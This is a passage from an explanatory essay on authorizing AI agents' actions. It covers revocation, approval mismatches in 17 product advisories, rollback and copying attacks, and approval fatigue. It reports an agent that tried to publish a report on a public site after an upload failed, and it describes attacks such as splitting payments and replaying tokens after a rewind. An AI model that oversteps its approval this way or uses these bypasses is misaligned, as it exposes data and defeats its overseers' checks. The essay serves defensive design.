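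These are serious objections to letting agents vote or vouch for one another. They matter much less for an agent that asks a service to do something, because the service can check the company's records and ignore what the agent claims. Santos-Grueiro assumes that an attacker may control the web pages, tool results and messages that the agent reads, and he doesn't trust the agent either. He does trust the services that issue approvals, the programs that collect the evidence and the service that makes the change. If an issuer signs a false approval, his proofs no longer apply.

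Refusal is less effective against a holder that tries something else. Node A's program has a fixed response to an error, such as retrying or stopping, but an agent can invent its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude couldn't upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Nothing suggests that Claude was misled or meant harm, since publishing the report would in a sense have completed the upload.

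A company therefore has to check every way an agent could cause an effect, including ways that nobody expected. Each step may be permitted on its own. In one test from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attack split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when there was a limit.

### Mandates that overlap and are written in words

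A group needs only one leader, so a single rising number is enough to determine whose requests to refuse. But several mandates can be valid at once. Two managers may each approve the same release, and the newer approval doesn't cancel the older one. Together, valid mandates can also allow more than the user intended, as when an orchestrator gives each helper a copy of its budget.

Overlap complicates the records, but the method still works. Zhou and Zhang propose a form of counting in which agents that share a limit reserve their part of it in a common record before they act.

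A permission's meaning is harder to preserve than a count. Zhou and Zhang also describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Common OAuth permissions are also too broad. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a permission such as `files.read` doesn't specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients or that access should end with the task.

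Passing a mandate along in conversation also risks changing its meaning. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that messages between agents can drift in meaning over several exchanges even when no single step has an obvious error. After ten handovers, an instruction such as "release it unless customers would notice" may not mean the same thing to the tenth agent as it did to the manager, whereas an epoch number would be unchanged.

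### Seventeen flaws in three products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about mismatches between approvals and actions in products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two the coding tool Cursor, and two Claude Code. In five cases an approval remained in effect after something changed, and in the other twelve the approval had never covered the action. The first two rows below come from the five, and the remaining rows come from the twelve.

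| Product | What the user or operator had allowed | What the product ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The script after its contents had changed |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The same action after the policy had become stricter |
| Cursor | A command shown on the screen | The command with arguments that the screen had hidden |
| OpenClaw | A run on one machine | The run on another machine |
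| Claude Code | A plugin at one exact version | A different version under a branch of the same name |

Someone tightened the rules in only one of the five cases, the queued action. In the other four, a script, link, search path or configuration entry changed after the approval was given. An epoch would have caught those changes only if they had raised it, and a lease would have limited how long the approval could be misused.

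In the other twelve cases the approval was current, so neither a lease nor an epoch would have helped. The product needed to compare the action with what the person had agreed to. The vendors of the three products fixed the flaws with such checks, for example by showing the full command or tying the approval to one machine. A permission system that borrows only the check for whether authority is still valid from distributed systems would miss most of the flaws in this sample.

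The sample can't show how often either failure happens. OpenClaw's large share may mean that it had more flaws or that its developers published more of them. Santos-Grueiro fixed his selection rules before reading the advisories, but the rules affect the result by excluding forged approvals, errors in parsing commands and actions that ran without approval. He also set aside four more cases as open to dispute. A language model that independently applied the same rules agreed with 18 of his 21 decisions on what to include.

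The ratio of twelve to five is also a poor guide to what companies face, because vendors publish advisories about faults in their own products. If a company builds a deployment service that never checks its approval system, a manager's withdrawal of approval can fail there every week, and no vendor will have a flaw to announce. The sample therefore probably underrepresents failures of ordinary withdrawals.

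### When the purpose lapses

An approval can lose its purpose while every recorded fact stays current. For example, if another engineer has already fixed the problem that version 7 was meant to solve, the deployment still passes every check. A database leader does not have this problem, because the group elects it to lead until the next election, with no further purpose that could lapse.

Lawyers have long dealt with this problem in human agents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a widely used summary of American law, an agent's authority ends, even without revocation, when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal, the person it acts for, would no longer agree. An employee who knew about the other engineer's fix would have no authority to release version 7 without asking.

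The same rules are more lenient about withdrawal, which takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. A human release agent who hadn't heard about a 09:20 withdrawal would still have had authority at 09:30. The law applies to relationships between persons, so it doesn't directly govern a program. It also relies on the agent to judge what its principal would want, while leases and fencing tokens exist to avoid relying on the holder's judgment.

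Designers can close part of this gap by expressing the approval's purpose as a fact the deployment service can check. The approval could require that the problem report still be open, so that the service refuses once someone has closed it. That works only if the manager thought to include this condition and the other engineer closes the report. When nobody wrote down the reason for an approval, the remaining protections are a short end time and the agent's own judgment, which often failed in Santos-Grueiro's tests when no notice arrived.

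### Effects that nobody can refuse or recall

The person who receives an email doesn't check whether the sender's approval has ended. Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of revocation depends on how far an action has gone. It can block the next read of a database, but it can't remove a copy the agent has already made or recall a message that has already arrived. Disclosures also have no remedy equivalent to a refund for an unauthorized purchase.

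Nodes have this difficulty too. If a bank's computer crashes after telling a customer that a payment has gone through, it can restore its own records, but it can't take back what it told the customer. Researchers call this the output commit problem, and the usual remedy is to hold outgoing messages until it's certain they won't have to be retracted. A company can do the same for an agent by sending all the agent's mail through a gateway that checks the approval first.

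The position of that gateway matters more for agents than for nodes. When the store refuses A's write, the file is unharmed. If an agent sends customer records to an outside analysis service and the service refuses the request, it has already received the records. Santos-Grueiro's check covers the change that a service makes, and he notes that preventing disclosure requires a separate check where the data leaves.

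### Copied, replaced and restored agents

Operators can run a second copy of an agent, replace it with a new version, or return it to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state). Any of these can bring back authority that had ended.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that deletes customer data. A manager approves the deletion of Alice's records, and the agent uses the single-use token that comes with the approval. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the token, so it has the token again and no memory of using it. The employee tells the agent to delete Bob's records. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both trials, while one that kept a list of used tokens refused every attempt. Two trials are enough here because the outcome follows from how each service checks tokens.

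Restoring an agent also stops a bank from recognising a repeated payment by its fixed reference number, because the language model writes the request afresh. The restored agent produced a new reference number in all ten trials, and the simulated bank paid twice each time, but it never did so in ten trials without a restore. The researchers used one model, Qwen3-32B, and haven't built the remedy they propose. Few others have worked on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27.

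*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) proposes a way to keep authority from growing when agents modify or copy themselves. It starts with an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two improved copies of itself. Each copy stays within the original's limits, so a system that checks them separately approves both, and together they can spend 200 units.

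The proposed remedy is a ledger that the agents can't alter. It gives every version a new number, even when the code is identical to an earlier version, and records which version each one came from.

| Event | What the ledger does |
|---|---|
| Someone replaces the agent | It retires the old version and activates the new one in one indivisible step. |
| The agent splits into copies | It retires the original and divides what is left. If the original had spent 25 of 100 units, the copies share at most 75. |
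| Someone revokes a version's authority | It refuses new requests from every version descended from that one, including any that were offline at the time. |
| Someone restores an earlier version | It treats the restored agent as a new version. Spent units stay spent, and old approvals stay used. |

A descendant of a revoked version can continue only with a new grant from an independent source. This applies the epoch method to a family tree instead of a sequence of leaders, which shows that the older methods can handle copying, even though it is a difference between agents and nodes.

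Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it decided all of them correctly. A rule that checked each version separately got 29 right and missed the copied budget. A rule that refused every changed agent got only 18 right, because it also blocked every legitimate update. They killed the prototype at 16 points during a replacement, and it never recovered with both versions active or with neither.

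They chose the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who is sending it commands or run its ledger across several machines. The guarantee holds only if every protected action passes through the ledger. It doesn't cover agents that merge, so two versions can't combine their permissions under these rules without a new grant.

### Work left half done

When a Raft group replaces its leader, the new leader can discard commands that the old one never confirmed, and clients can send them again. But the steps an agent has finished usually remain in effect at other companies. If an agent cancels a hotel booking and loses its authority before making the new one, the traveller has no room.

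In Santos-Grueiro's 18-task study, each model faced 108 changes on services that checked authority. In 66, the agent lost its approval or its right to continue and got no replacement, so it could only stop. That proportion reflects which changes the study tested. But any strict check will sometimes stop an agent between two steps that belong together, and the person who withdraws the approval may not know how far the agent has got.

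An issuer could reduce this problem by granting the agent, in advance, a second, narrow permission to restore the old booking or finish the new one after the main permission ends. The second permission would need its own limits and end time, or it would become another way to keep acting on withdrawn authority.

### Renewals that nobody reads

Permissions that expire quickly need frequent renewal, and people who have to keep renewing them may stop paying attention. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a study that tested this more directly, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session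 and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make them go away.

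A record of past renewals is weak evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Asking users for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated users who became more likely to approve with every prompt. When the policy required prompts only for amounts and new payees, attacks still succeeded in 31 percent of sessions, mostly through actions that triggered no prompt. The simulation used an assumed rate for this fatigue, so the exact figure means little.

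People do seem to read some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This favours having a person renew the whole task at long intervals while software renews its short-lived credentials, as in AgentBound's two-part permission. The comparison with nodes offers no guidance here, because lock services aren't subject to approval fatigue.

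### Dependence on the issuer

If services refuse every action that lacks current evidence of authority, an outage at the issuer stops every agent that depends on it, including those whose permission nobody has questioned. EC2's leases lapsed similarly during the DynamoDB outage. Santos-Grueiro treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse and accepts that an outage may block legitimate work, but he hasn't tested an outage.

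Distributed systems handle crashes well by running the issuer as a group of machines. Three copies of the approval system can keep working after one fails, but protecting against one copy that an attacker controls takes at least four copies and an algorithm built for Byzantine nodes. The risk is greater with Zhu and Wang's ledger, which decides for every version of every agent it manages. A company that stops trusting its agents has to trust the issuer instead, and an attacker who takes control of the issuer can give any agent a valid approval for anything.
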